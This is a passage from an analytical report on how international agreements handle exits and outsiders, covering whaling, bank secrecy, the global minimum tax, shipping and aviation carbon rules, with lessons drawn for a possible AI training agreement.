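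That body has not displaced the IWC, and Norway and Iceland now belong to both. Still, the later conduct of the three whaling states fits Caron's argument fairly well. Norway kept its exemption and has never left over the moratorium. Iceland had no exemption, left, and returned only with one. Japan gave up its exemption under pressure and eventually left. Three cases can't settle the matter, and Japan also had a court defeat and a lost vote to resent. But if the members' aim was to keep whaling states inside, allowing objections worked better than pressing states to withdraw them.

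Another argument for lawful exits is that they kept the whaling countries talking and their catches on record. The Los Angeles Times' *Whaling Nations Try to Chip Away at International Commission Ban* supports the first claim. It reports that in May 1993 Norway, which had already lodged its objection, was asking the commission to treat small coastal whaling as a separate category, while Japan was asking for an interim allocation of minke whales.

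The second part is weaker. The commission's table has a Norwegian number for every year, but it also has Japan's catches for the years after Japan left, so reporting doesn't depend on membership. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, complains that Norway refuses to give the commission data on its hunt, presumably meaning more than the totals. A lawful exit also doesn't stop a state from cheating. The Soviet Union could have objected to any limit, yet it hid nearly 180,000 kills from the commission between the late 1940s and the 1970s. Other members would have seen an objection and might have filed their own.

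Another drawback of the exits, which catch numbers do not reflect, is that Norway, Iceland and Japan each choose their own quotas. Because the moratorium sets every commercial limit at zero, the commission does not set quotas for the commercial hunts that take place anyway.

For an AI agreement, Article VIII is a more worrying precedent than the objection procedure. If a cap on training runs let each government issue its own research permits, a company could describe almost any large run as research. An objection is at least visible, and the second 90 days would give rivals time to respond. They might object as well, and probably would in a race between two leading states. Members of the whaling convention, by contrast, risked little by staying bound while Norway hunted minke whales.

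### Demand, and the latest season

Whaling countries may want fewer whales than they used to. Norway's government allowed its whalers to catch 1,641 minke whales in 2026, but they took 418, about a quarter, and few fishers still hunt, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). A treaty limit did not cause the shortfall. *Ordfører vil fange større hval* (Rapp, 2026) reports that Måsøy's mayor, Ingrid Majala, wants to let whalers hunt humpbacks too, but the government is sceptical.

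Iceland's last active whaling company, Hvalur, caught 93 fin whales in 2026 against a quota of 150. Skessuhorn's *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026) attributes the shortfall to bad weather, which kept the boats in port for 25 days, and to the requirement that 34 of the 150 come from waters too far east to be practical. In 2025, by contrast, Hvalur did not hunt at all, and its managing director, Kristján Loftsson, blamed poor prices in Japan.

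People in Japan ate about 230,000 tonnes of whale meat in 1962 and now eat around 2,000 tonnes a year. Most of the decline came before the moratorium, as whales became scarce and other meat became cheap. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018) describes commercial whaling as propped up by government subsidies. Japan has nonetheless widened its hunt, adding fin whales in May 2024, and its 2026 season opened in early April, according to IFAW's *Say No to Japan's Cruel Commercial Whaling Programme*. According to Statista, countries outside the commission killed 294 whales in 2023, and Japan killed essentially all of them.

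Demand explains less about the 1980s. In both 1985/86 and 1986/87, the Japanese fleet took exactly 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic and the Soviet fleet exactly 3,028. The two fleets would hardly have repeated their catches exactly unless they were filling fixed quotas, so buyers would probably have taken more. The next season the two fleets together took 273. Falling demand can't account for such a drop in one year, but the moratorium and the American threats behind it can. Demand probably does explain why the exits have stayed small since then and why no other country has rushed to use them.

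The whaling treaty's effects are also hard to separate from the market's, because members' import bans and a separate treaty on wildlife trade closed almost every foreign market for whale products. Norway could export only because it, like Japan and Iceland, had also opted out of the wildlife treaty's trade ban.

The moratorium looks safe. At the commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a way to resume commercial whaling, with Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo as co-sponsors. Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). None of these states has a commercial whaling fleet, but each has the same vote as a large state, and Japan spent years courting small members with aid.

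Iceland may soon choose to stop whaling. Its government, which has a majority in parliament, plans to submit a bill in February 2027 to ban it permanently, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026). Loftsson expects to survive the bill because earlier ones never became law. Gronholt-Pedersen (2026), in *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*, cites a poll in which 41% of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it. Hvalur employs about 150 people in the whaling season, so few Icelanders would lose work if the bill passed.

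## Rules that follow money abroad: bank secrecy and the minimum tax

Norway and Japan refused the whaling moratorium because they wanted to hunt whales. A tax haven, by contrast, earns money from foreigners who want to escape their own countries' taxes, so its business depends on other countries keeping those taxes.

Suppose a French saver earns 4% a year, or €40,000, on €1 million in the bank. If France taxes that interest at 40%, a secret account abroad saves her €16,000. The foreign bank can charge €6,000 for the secrecy and still leave her €10,000 better off. The haven gains the bank's wages, licence fees and taxes, and loses almost no revenue because it has few savers of its own to tax.

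Companies can legally do something similar. A company puts its trademarks in a subsidiary in a haven, and its other subsidiaries pay to use them. Profits then fall where the company operates and rise in the haven, although the company has not moved any production. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (Haufler and Kato, 2024) cites an estimate that more than a third of the profits companies earn abroad end up in havens.

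### Why twelve treaties were not enough

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 threatened tax havens with economic sanctions. The OECD listed 42 that did not comply with its standard, and a haven could get off the list by signing 12 treaties to exchange bank information. Within five days every haven had promised to do so, and by the end of the year havens had signed more than 300. But almost a third of that year's treaties were between two havens, so they did not help the countries losing tax revenue.

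The treaties were weak because a tax office had to name a particular person and show good grounds for suspicion before the haven would answer. The United States made only 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, under more than 80 treaties, while a single Swiss bank admitted it had over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) measured how the treaties affected deposits. It used confidential quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. For example, it compared the change in French deposits in Switzerland after those two countries signed a treaty with the change in deposits between pairs of countries that had not signed one. This method removes the effects of fixed differences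 between pairs, such as distance or a common language, and of shocks that affected every haven at once.

A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Probably only half of the money belonged to tax evaders, so their deposits may have fallen by about 22%. Most evaders did not react.

Those who did react mostly moved their money to another haven. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits across all the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion, which suggests that leakage was close to 1.

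Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties, so it is less likely that the treaty-signing havens were losing business for some other reason. The figures omit shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of the foreign money in Switzerland, and they assign an account held through a Panamanian shell company to Panama. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that evaders who used such companies may have reacted much more strongly. But they found no sign that the treaties made Europeans with Swiss accounts more honest. In 2011 French residents declared only about a tenth of the interest they earned there.

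The twelve-treaty rule thus rewarded havens for signing as few treaties as they could. Johannesen and Zucman recommended a single agreement covering every haven at once. Elsayyad and Konrad had reached the same conclusion by modeling what happens when havens are closed one by one.

### FATCA: reporting or a 30% charge

The United States had meanwhile stopped relying on requests. In March 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which applies to foreign banks directly, whether or not their governments agree:

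1. A foreign bank must find out which of its customers are American and report their names, balances and income every year.
2. If it refuses, whoever pays it interest or dividends from the United States must hold back 30% and send that to the US tax authority.
3. A customer who will not say whether he is American can face the same deduction.

The deductions began in July 2014. Suppose a bank on a small island owns $500 million of American bonds paying 4%, or $20 million a year. If it refuses to report, it loses $6 million of that a year, even if it has only a handful of American customers. It can avoid the charge by selling the bonds, but for most banks that would mean giving up the world's largest financial market. Many found it easier to close their American customers' accounts.

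In many countries, privacy law barred banks from giving customers' data to foreign governments. The US Treasury therefore offered agreements under which a bank usually reports to its own country's tax office, which passes the data to the US. More than 100 jurisdictions accepted. Jersey signed in December 2013, less than two months after signing a similar agreement with Britain, according to PwC's *Jersey, Channel Islands*. Once tax havens had agreed to report to the US, they found it hard to refuse other governments.

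FATCA did not need the consent of large states either. In 2014 the United States broke off FATCA talks with Russia over the annexation of Crimea, and Russia responded by passing a law that let its banks report directly to the US tax authorities. The 30% withholding tax would have hurt Russia's banks more than the quarrel with Washington hurt its government.

Unlike the trade bans in the ozone treaty, which gave outsiders a reason to join, FATCA penalized each bank separately, so no one had to join anything. It worked without a coalition only because almost every bank needed American assets, and few other states could have done it alone.

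### The Common Reporting Standard and its largest outsider

The OECD modeled its 2014 Common Reporting Standard on FATCA. Each participating government requires its banks to identify customers who are tax residents of other participating countries. The banks report balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds, and the tax offices exchange the data once a year. If an account belongs to a shell company, the bank must identify the person who controls the company. The first exchanges took place in September 2017. Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands all take part.

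The United States has not joined. It says the FATCA agreements already provide for exchange, but it sends much less information than it receives. Under the usual agreement, the American tax office reports the interest that foreign individuals earn on bank deposits and some other American income. It does not report account balances or the owners behind companies. The US government acknowledged in those agreements that the exchange should become equal and promised to support the necessary legislation, but Congress never passed it.

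A Swiss bank must therefore report an American's account to the US government, even if he holds it through a company. But if a Swiss resident holds a Miami account through a Delaware company, the Swiss government is not told. In 2021 Congress required companies to disclose their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

A small state would have struggled to maintain such a position. Since 2017 the EU has kept a blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, and one of its tests is whether they exchange information automatically. The list has included several small islands but not the United States.

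### Where the deposits went

In *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) used the same kind of bank data to study the new standard. They found that foreigners' deposits in havens fell by somewhat more than a tenth, mostly when a haven wrote the standard into its own law, before it had sent any data abroad. Economists at the OECD estimated a larger fall, of about a fifth, once the exchanges began. Casi and her colleagues also found that deposits rose in the United States, and suggested that the country was becoming an attractive place to evade tax.

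Lukas Hakelberg and Max Schaub had made the stronger claim, in *The Redistributive Impact of Hypocrisy in International Taxation* (2018), that the United States drew business away from the traditional havens by using its power to end secrecy elsewhere while keeping it at home. Banking statistics showing that money left those havens while the United States gained are consistent with this.

The statistics can't show why the money moved. American interest rates rose from the end of 2015 while European rates stayed near or below zero, so honest savers also had good reason to hold dollars. The United States had already exempted foreigners' bank interest from tax for decades before FATCA. But deposit figures leave out trusts and property, where much hidden wealth probably sits. It is hard to dispute that the United States offers a service other countries have had to stop offering, but how much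 it has gained from this is still unclear.

Even allowing for the money that moved to the United States, the standard, with its one very large gap, seems to have achieved far more than the treaties of 2009, which had thousands of small ones. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, from the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimates that households still held about as much wealth offshore, relative to world output, as a decade earlier, but that the untaxed part had shrunk to about a third of its earlier size. One reason may be that moving money to Miami only helps evaders whose banks and advisers will set up an American company for them, while in 2009 they only had to ask a Swiss banker for a transfer to Singapore.

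### How the 15% minimum tax works

Information exchange does little to stop companies from shifting profits, because they usually do it openly. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a global minimum tax of 15%, often called Pillar Two. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Haufler and Kato calculate that these groups are about 30% of multinationals but earn roughly 90% of all multinational profits.

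Tax offices calculate a multinational group's tax rate separately for each country. If the rate in one country is below 15%, another government can collect the difference as a top-up tax. For example, if a German group's subsidiary in a tax haven employs nobody, earns €100 million and pays 5% tax, the top-up tax is 10% of €100 million, or €10 million. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) explains which governments may collect it, and in what order.

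1. The haven may collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the haven does not, the parent's country may do so. In this case that is Germany.
3. If neither acts, other countries where the group operates may share it. This is the backstop, officially the Undertaxed Profits Rule.

| Who acts | Haven collects | Germany collects | Other countries collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
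| Nobody | €5m | 0 | 0 | €5m |
| The haven | €15m | 0 | 0 | €15m |
| Germany | €5m | €10m | 0 | €15m |
| Other countries | €5m | 0 | €10m | €15m |

Countries using the backstop divide the money according to where the group has its staff and its physical assets, each counting for half. If 60% of the staff and 30% of the assets are in France, and the rest are in Spain, France's share is (60% + 30%) / 2 = 45%, or €4.5 million, and Spain collects the other €5.5 million.

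The haven can no longer save the company money. If it keeps its rate at 5%, €10 million goes to Germany, France or Spain, so the haven may as well collect the money itself. The last haven to hold out also gains nothing, whereas under the 2009 treaties it could have taken everybody's business. Moving the parent from Germany to a country without the tax wouldn't help the company either, because France and Spain would still collect under the backstop.

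Havens have mostly reacted as this reasoning suggests. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had a domestic top-up tax, including most of those with low or no corporate tax. Ireland kept its general rate at 12.5% and tops up large groups to 15%, and Switzerland, Hungary, Bulgaria, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also tax large and small companies at different rates. Cyprus and Gibraltar raised the rate for all companies. Haufler and Kato expected this split. In their model, havens apply the minimum to large groups once it is high enough, but keep competing for smaller ones. The smaller groups' profits outside the rule exceed €300 billion.

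An agreement on AI could copy only part of this design. If one country taxes a profit too lightly, another can collect the difference later, but charging for a forbidden training run afterwards would not undo it. Members could still bar a company from selling a model in their markets unless it had followed their limits wherever it trained the model. A haven would then have little to offer a company that needs those customers, though this would not stop a government that wanted the model for its own use.

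### Section 899

The Biden administration helped push the minimum tax through in 2021, but Congress never adopted it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared that the deal had "no force or effect" in the United States. Other countries could still use the backstop to tax American companies' low-taxed profits, including profits made in the United States. The countries applying the tax had agreed not to tax those domestic profits for the time being, but this protection was due to run out from 2026.

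The American government correctly called the backstop extraterritorial. FATCA is extraterritorial in much the same way, since both rules reach foreign firms through their business in the country that applies them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives responded with section 899 of its tax bill. If a country had taxes that the United States considered discriminatory, such as the backstop, its residents and companies would have paid more tax on their American income. In the House version, the extra tax would have risen by 5 percentage points a year to a maximum of 20, so the standard 30% tax on dividends paid abroad could have reached 50%. FATCA had used a charge on payments leaving the United States to obtain information from foreign banks, and section 899 would have used one to stop foreign governments from taxing American companies.

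On 28 June 2025 the G7 announced a shared understanding that would "exclude US parented groups" from both the parent top-up and the backstop, on their profits at home and abroad, according to Simmons & Simmons' *G7 statement on application of Pillar Two to US* (2025). The G7's reason was that American companies already faced a minimum tax of their own. The G7's statement (2025) also listed the removal of section 899 from the Senate's bill among the governments' considerations.

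Accounts of who moved first differ. Dawn's *G7 agrees to avoid higher taxes for US companies* reported that the G7 created the new system in response to the American offer to drop the tax. Bruegel says the United States suspended the threat only after France and Germany had given way. Either way, the two sides made an exchange, and the United States gave up only a measure it had not yet enacted.

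Bruegel argues that EU countries had markets large enough to keep applying the backstop to American companies, but agreed to exempt them for fear of retaliation. The EU could also have refused by pointing out that changing its tax directive requires every member's consent. Instead, the negotiators framed the exemption as a "safe harbour", a kind of exception the directive already allows, so the European Commission could say that no amendment was necessary.

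### The side-by-side arrangement

On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the forum that runs the minimum tax adopted the full package. Groups whose parent is based in a qualifying country owe no top-up tax under the parent rule or the backstop for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Any country can in principle apply, but on the day of the announcement only the United States qualified, according to RSM. The other members presumably found a generally worded exemption easier to sign than one that named the United States.

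The American minimum tax is looser than the global one. Its rate is 14%, and it applies to a company's average tax rate across all its foreign profits, while the global rules test each country separately. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in the same haven, taxed at 5%, and another €100 million in Japan, taxed at 30%. Its average rate is 17.5%, so the United States charges nothing more. France and Spain can no longer collect the missing €10 million.

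The haven itself can still collect a domestic top-up tax from American subsidiaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American companies would remain subject "to only U.S. global minimum taxes", in US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*, but this overstates what he obtained. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's tax commissioner, confirmed in March that domestic top-up taxes still apply to American subsidiaries in EU countries, in *Answer given by Mr Hoekstra on behalf of the European Commission* (2026).

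The carve-out lets havens compete for American groups on tax rates again, which the backstop had prevented. A haven that repealed its domestic top-up could offer them a rate below 15%, as long as they had enough highly taxed profit elsewhere. It would still gain nothing from German groups, because Germany would collect the difference. The minimum for American companies now depends on havens choosing to keep their domestic top-ups. Most havens already have one, and the package contains incentives for countries to keep them.

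Countries that host holding companies also lost out. Many American groups own their European and Asian subsidiaries through a British company, and Britain could have charged a top-up tax on the low-taxed ones. It has lost that right, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal* explains.

The package also loosened the rules on tax breaks for everyone. Governments can now grant incentives tied to real activity without lowering a company's measured tax rate, as long as the incentives stay within a cap of 5.5% of its payroll or depreciation in that country, or 1% of its tangible assets. A company with a payroll of €200 million could receive up to €11 million this way. Bruegel expects the United States to benefit most, because its research credits take this form. It also worries that poorer countries will face renewed pressure to offer tax breaks.

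### Saved or hollowed out?

The tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate income tax, according to an OECD estimate reported by WDEZ. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* reached this estimate by comparing groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. The larger groups' tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, and their investment and employment did not measurably fall. One year is a short time for effects on investment to appear, and groups close to the threshold may not behave like the largest ones.

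Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* compares this with an earlier forecast of 6.5% to 8.1%. A likely reason for the gap is that many countries had not yet applied the rules in 2024, and the backstop was not yet in use. The carve-out can't explain it, because it did not start until 2026.

The newest forecast includes the exemption. In July the OECD (2026) estimated that the tax would eventually raise 3.2% to 5.4% of corporate tax revenue a year, which EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) gives as $91 billion to $155 billion. The OECD also expects profit shifting to be 22.6% to 44.6% lower than it would be without the tax. These figures are well below the old forecast, but the OECD changed its data and its model at the same time, so the difference can't be used to measure the cost of the exemption. The OECD also runs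 the scheme and has an interest in its success.

Tax havens are collecting revenue from the minimum tax, and Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains, according to an October *Financial Times* report excerpted in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026). Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, said fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. But he has a reason to sound confident, and companies may be waiting to see how the rules settle before deciding whether to leave.

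Haufler and Kato had predicted that havens would lose revenue. In their model, a haven starts at the rate that raises the most tax, so a forced increase loses more revenue from departing profits than it gains from the higher rate. Guernsey started from a general corporate rate of zero and relied on fees and jobs, so it can gain tax revenue even if some companies leave. Havens that already taxed foreign profits at a moderate rate are more likely to fit the model.

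The tax commentator Andrew Leahey suggests judging the minimum tax by whether multinationals pay more overall and have less reason to shift profits, which is a better test than whether havens get rich. Early evidence suggests that they do pay more. Whether they have less reason to shift profits depends on where they are headquartered, because an American group can still lower its bill by moving profit from a high-tax country to a haven that charges no top-up tax.

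Critics summarised by Regfollower say the deal gives up billions in revenue, exempts the most powerful multinationals and weakens the case for negotiating at the OECD at all. They want global tax reform to move to the United Nations. Defenders reply that the lost revenue was never available. In the version of this argument cited by the Cato Institute, a Democratic government would have tightened the American minimum tax and kept the money at home, a Republican one would have done what Trump did, and neither would have let Europe tax much American profit.

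Bruegel points out that without a deal the whole tax could have unravelled. Zorka Milin, a campaigner for corporate transparency quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, thinks the package both "waters down and preserves" it. The record so far fits her view better than either side's. The small states are still bound by the tax and still collect it, including from some American companies, but the United States escaped the two rules that would have let foreign governments tax its companies' profits elsewhere.

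The carve-out could spread. If companies based in Europe or Japan lose ground to exempt American rivals, their governments will want the same treatment, and each new exemption would leave the backstop covering fewer companies. The members have promised to review the arrangement in 2029, according to the Irish government's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026). By then they should know whether any haven has dropped its domestic top-up to attract American profits.

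## When a large outsider retaliates

The United States escaped two parts of the global minimum tax by threatening to tax other countries' companies. An outsider that makes such threats can break up an agreement it never joined, because the retaliation would hurt members more than the restriction itself does.

### Three steps and their conditions

1. A restriction costs the outsider's companies money. It must affect them directly, usually because they sell to members or use their ports and airports. The Kyoto Protocol limited only its members' own emissions, and the United States rejected it without punishing the countries that joined.
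2. The outsider threatens the supporters one by one. Each must depend on something the outsider can withhold cheaply, such as a market, visas or aircraft orders, and must believe that it would.
3. The supporters split, postpone the measure or exempt the outsider. This happens if they can't promise to bear the losses together, or if the voting rules let a few states hold everyone up.

The second step works best in a large vote, where one country's choice rarely decides anything. Suppose a measure is worth 100 to a small country, but its vote has only a 2% chance of deciding the result, so voting yes is worth 2 in expectation. If the outsider threatens a tariff that would cost the country 50, and the threat has a 10% chance of being real, voting yes costs an expected 5. The country abstains, although the measure is worth twice as much to it as the tariff would cost. If ten such countries vote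 as a bloc with a 30% chance of deciding the result, a yes vote is worth 30 to each of them. The threat then fails, as long as each country expects the bloc to break up if it leaves.

In the climate-club simulations, outsiders could retaliate only by taxing trade. Real governments have had more to choose from.

### The airline charge of 2012

Companies in the EU's carbon market must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From January 2012 the EU applied this rule to all flights to or from its airports, counting emissions along the whole route. An airline flying from Los Angeles to London owed allowances even for its emissions over Nevada. The European Commission expected the scheme to add between €2 and €12 to the price of a ticket. US airlines had challenged the law in court, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in December 2011.

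In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part in the EU's emissions trading scheme without government permission. Later that month 23 governments, including those of China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and drew up a list of possible countermeasures. In March Airbus's parent company said that China was holding up orders for its long-haul jets. Airbus and several European airlines then wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain to ask for a compromise.

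On 12 November 2012 the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" on charging for emissions from flights to and from places outside Europe. Two weeks later President Barack Obama signed a law allowing his transport secretary to forbid American airlines to comply with the EU's rules. The EU presented its retreat as a way to give the UN's civil aviation body time to agree on a global scheme. The body agreed on one in 2016, but that scheme only requires airlines to offset part of their emissions. The EU has not charged for flights to and from places outside Europe since the pause, and in 2023 it extended their exemption to the end of 2026. Airlines, including foreign ones, still pay for flights within Europe.

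The retreat was probably a response to pressure from European companies with something to lose in China. Disobedience by foreign airlines can't explain it, because by May 2012 only ten of them, eight Chinese and two Indian, had failed to submit their emissions data.

### The shipping framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has tried to price carbon in an industry that produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. Its draft Net-Zero Framework would require ships to burn steadily cleaner fuel. Ships that missed their targets would pay up to $380 a ton, according to Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Pressured Nations to Delay a Carbon Tax on Shipping* (2025). The money would reward clean fuels and help developing countries.

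Members approved the draft 63 to 16 in April 2025, in a vote that Saudi Arabia had demanded (UCL, 2025). The supporters included China, India, Japan and all 27 EU members, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. Formal adoption was due in October.

The United States had walked out of the April meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures". Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* describes how the warnings became more specific. Four cabinet secretaries issued a joint statement on 12 August, and by the eve of the October meeting the threatened measures included port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. A diplomatic note to other governments added tariffs, and higher port levies on ships owned, operated or flagged by countries supporting the framework, according to e-mc2.gr's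 *Trump threatens vulnerable countries before key shipping emissions vote*.

Officials also made threats in private, according to *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, which drew on nine diplomats involved in the talks. The diplomats said officials warned that Filipino sailors could not go ashore in American ports and told a Jamaican negotiator that he would never visit the United States again. Officials used the harshest language with small countries that depend on the American economy. The White House and two departments denied intimidating anyone, though they acknowledged derailing the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had spoken with officials in about 20 countries.

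On 17 October members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision by a year. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports 21 abstentions, including Greece and Cyprus, which broke with the rest of the EU.

The voting rules helped the opponents, because adoption needed two-thirds of the votes while a motion to adjourn needed only 54 of the 106 cast, as Lloyd's List explained. Even after adoption, states with more than half of the world's registered shipping tonnage could have overturned the framework by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Under the pollution convention that the framework would amend, objections from a third of the member states would also have been enough. Very few merchant ships fly the American flag, so by either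 route the United States would have needed other governments to object with it.

Even researchers who supported the framework disagree about how much the threats achieved. The UCL group first took the change in votes since April as evidence that the pressure had worked. A week later, in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, it still considered American and Saudi pressure central but found the full shift "difficult to decompose". Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* points out that some countries voted for delay because they were unsure what the procedure would lead to. China also voted for delay, and a visa threat is unlikely to have moved it. Greece and Cyprus have large shipping industries to protect.

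The framework regained some of its lost support at the next full meeting, which ended on 1 May 2026. Fifty-nine states accepted the original framework as the basis for further work, according to UCL Shipping and Oceans Research Group's *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework* (2026). Five of them had voted for delay in October, and ten had abstained or taken no position. Twenty-four states supported a rival plan with no carbon price. Meanwhile, E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* reports, American officials were drafting a cable calling for an end to any consideration of the framework.

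The decisive session was due on 4 December 2026, but members never reconvened it. In its place they approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes:

- The framework had two sets of targets, a looser and a stricter one, and ships paid according to which they missed. The outline begins with a single set that later splits in two, and gives neither the date of the split nor the targets.
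- Shipowners could invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund. The idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Because the investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target.

The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the next one-day session is set for 8 April 2027 and that the adoption vote may be taken up again that October. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had again threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of supporting states.

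Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote. He argued that forcing the issue at the expense of unity would make it harder to write the guidelines and check compliance later (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since ships call at ports everywhere and a rule that half the ports ignored would be hard to run. But if an organization waits for unity, an outsider can stop it without winning a majority. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country would consider going to the International Court of Justice instead.

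### The letter about China's AI organization

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed the American declaration on AI in June. The letter said they would lose their place in the US-led AI coalition if they also joined China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). At the time, only Kazakhstan, which could supply critical minerals, was known to have joined both.

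*Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) described the letter as still unsent on 17 August, and there seems to be no public record of the State Department sending it since. The Chinese organization had grown from 29 members to 38 in its first month (*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). We can infer little about the threat's effect from this growth, because almost all of it came before the draft became public.

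The letter differs from the other cases because China's organization has not capped anyone's compute or put any data off limits, so the United States had no restriction to resist. It was preparing to penalize membership before the members had agreed on any rules, which may be the easiest time to do it. Any later proposal for AI limits from that organization would start with fewer American partners as members. The draft also relied on a milder threat than the shipping campaign did. A country that lost its place in the coalition would lose a benefit, so it would turn China down only if it valued that benefit more than what China offered.

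### Two measures that lasted

The EU's carbon border charge, formally the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, has so far survived opposition from the United States, China, India and Russia. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making these goods, at the price European factories pay.

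European factories still receive some allowances free, so importers get a matching discount. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU's benchmark for an efficient mill is 1.4 tonnes, and allowances cost €80:

- In 2026 a mill gets 97.5% of the benchmark free, or 1.365 tonnes. The importer pays for the other 0.635 tonnes, about €51.
- By 2034 the free allowances will have ended, and the importer pays for all 2 tonnes, or €160.

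The EU subtracts any carbon price the maker has already paid at home. The law as it took effect exempts only countries that belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it, such as Norway and Switzerland. The charge therefore applies to both American and Chinese steel, under the same formula.

The EU has made concessions in how it applies the rule. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the Commission promised to work on "additional flexibilities", mainly for small American businesses. It was already exempting all importers, whatever country they buy from, that bring in less than 50 tonnes a year, which frees about 90% of importers but leaves 99% of the emissions covered. China complains most about default values, the emissions figures the EU uses when a factory supplies no verified data of its own. On the day the charge began, China's commerce ministry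 called the default values for Chinese goods unfair and threatened to respond. India failed to get an exemption in the trade deal it concluded that month, but the EU promised to extend to India any flexibility it gave to others. The EU would therefore find it hard to exempt only American steel.

The biggest difference from 2012 is that European steelmakers have reason to fight an exemption for foreign rivals. In 2012, Airbus and the airlines had asked their governments to back down. Steelmakers are losing their free allowances as the border charge rises, so exempting their rivals would hurt them. The rule also needs no cooperation from abroad, because the importer inside the EU pays the charge. The goods it covers are a small part of what the United States sells to Europe.

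Still, nobody has paid anything yet. The EU starts selling certificates for 2026 imports in February 2027, and the hardest test may come when payments are due or as the discount shrinks.

Digital services taxes allow a closer comparison, because France and Canada passed nearly the same tax and both came under pressure from the United States. France introduced a 3% tax on the revenue of large online companies, most of them American, in 2019. The United States threatened tariffs on French wine, cheese and handbags. France suspended collection for most of 2020 while the two sides talked, then resumed it, and the United States shelved its tariffs in January 2021. The first payments under Canada's tax, also set at 3%, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada dropped it, while France was still collecting its own.

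Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and France sends less than a tenth. This is probably the main reason for the difference, though France was also lucky that a new American president took office two weeks after the tariffs were due.

### What the survivors had in common

| Measure | Who had to agree | Industry at home | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
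| Airline charge | EU | Wanted to retreat | Long-haul flights exempt |
| Shipping framework | Two-thirds of IMO members voting | Main shipowners' group wanted a global rule | Not adopted |
| Canada's digital tax | Canada | Exporters feared tariffs | Dropped |
| France's digital tax | France | Exporters feared tariffs | Survived the threat |
| Carbon border charge | EU | Steelmakers need it | In force, first bills due in 2027 |

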